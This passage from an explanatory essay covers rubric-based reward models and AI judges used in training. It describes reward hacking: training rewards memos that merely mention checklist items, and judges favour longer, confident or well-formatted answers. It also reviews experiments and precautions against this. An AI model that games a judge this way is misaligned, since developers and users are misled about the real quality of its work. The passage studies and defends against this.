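If four settlement memos score 0.5, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9, training pushes the model towards whatever distinguishes the memo that scored 0.9. That memo may analyse the insurer's right to approve a settlement, or it may only mention the insurer and have passed the judge anyway. The reward is the same in either case, and mentioning the insurer is easier to learn than analysing its right.

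*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that appearances can easily mislead AI judges. It contains 1,147 pairs of answers that are hard to judge, including many where the worse answer is much longer, better formatted or more confident. Most ordinary AI judges and reward models, which score answers for training, chose the better answer 40% to 47% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. Methods in which a model first wrote its own rubric reached about 58%. Rubrics written by people raised accuracy by a further 27 percentage points.

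Zhang and colleagues chose difficult pairs, so these figures exaggerate how often judges fail on ordinary work. But training a model against a judge also tends to produce the cases that the judge gets wrong. The human rubrics are a promising defence, although reviewers had removed any criteria they considered subjective. The results are therefore stronger evidence that well-written standards help when people agree on them than when people dispute them.

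Length may inflate scores less when judges have specific criteria. In Lin's study, Sonnet's exam answers were more than twice as long as Luna's but earned almost the same average mark. On ProfBench, switching GPT-5's verbosity setting from low to high nearly doubled the length of its reports but raised its score only from 62.2% to 66.3%, and some of that gain may reflect useful extra content. Length is a bigger problem when it lets a model name more items on the checklist. In the earlier medical experiment, naming an item raised the score even without any analysis of it.

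In a small-scale experiment, Rao and Callison-Burch trained a model with 4 billion parameters using rubric scores as the reward. Gemini 3 Flash judged the model's answers against expert-written criteria, with an average of about seven per request. On 81 requests kept out of training, the average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 and the answers became a third shorter, so training on a rubric doesn't always make answers longer. Style, phrasing and format improved most, while the model still failed some criteria about content and facts.

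Even this modest gain is uncertain. The researchers picked the best of ten saved versions of the model using the same 81 requests, which favours a lucky result. When they generated new answers and had GPT-5.4 mini grade them, the gain was only 0.023 and could easily have been chance. The original gain may have depended partly on using Gemini as the judge, but the experiment can't show how much because both the answers and the judge changed.

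These experiments give some support to a few precautions. Developers can check progress with a judge from another company and with experts' criteria left out of the reward. They can also stop training early, since the average training score in Rao and Callison-Burch's experiment peaked in the third of five passes through the data. Changing how criteria are combined can help too, although in the medical experiment it recovered less than half of the lost quality. Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to make exploitation worse when the judge comes from the same family as the model being trained, but they haven't tested this.

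None of these precautions helps when the reward represents only one stakeholder. Suppose a developer uses the lawyer's weights and the judge applies them perfectly. Training will favour memos like A over memos like D, which raises the lawyer's total but lowers the other two stakeholders' totals. The reward rises without the model exploiting any flaw in the judge, so the developer would have to track each stakeholder's score separately during training to notice the loss.
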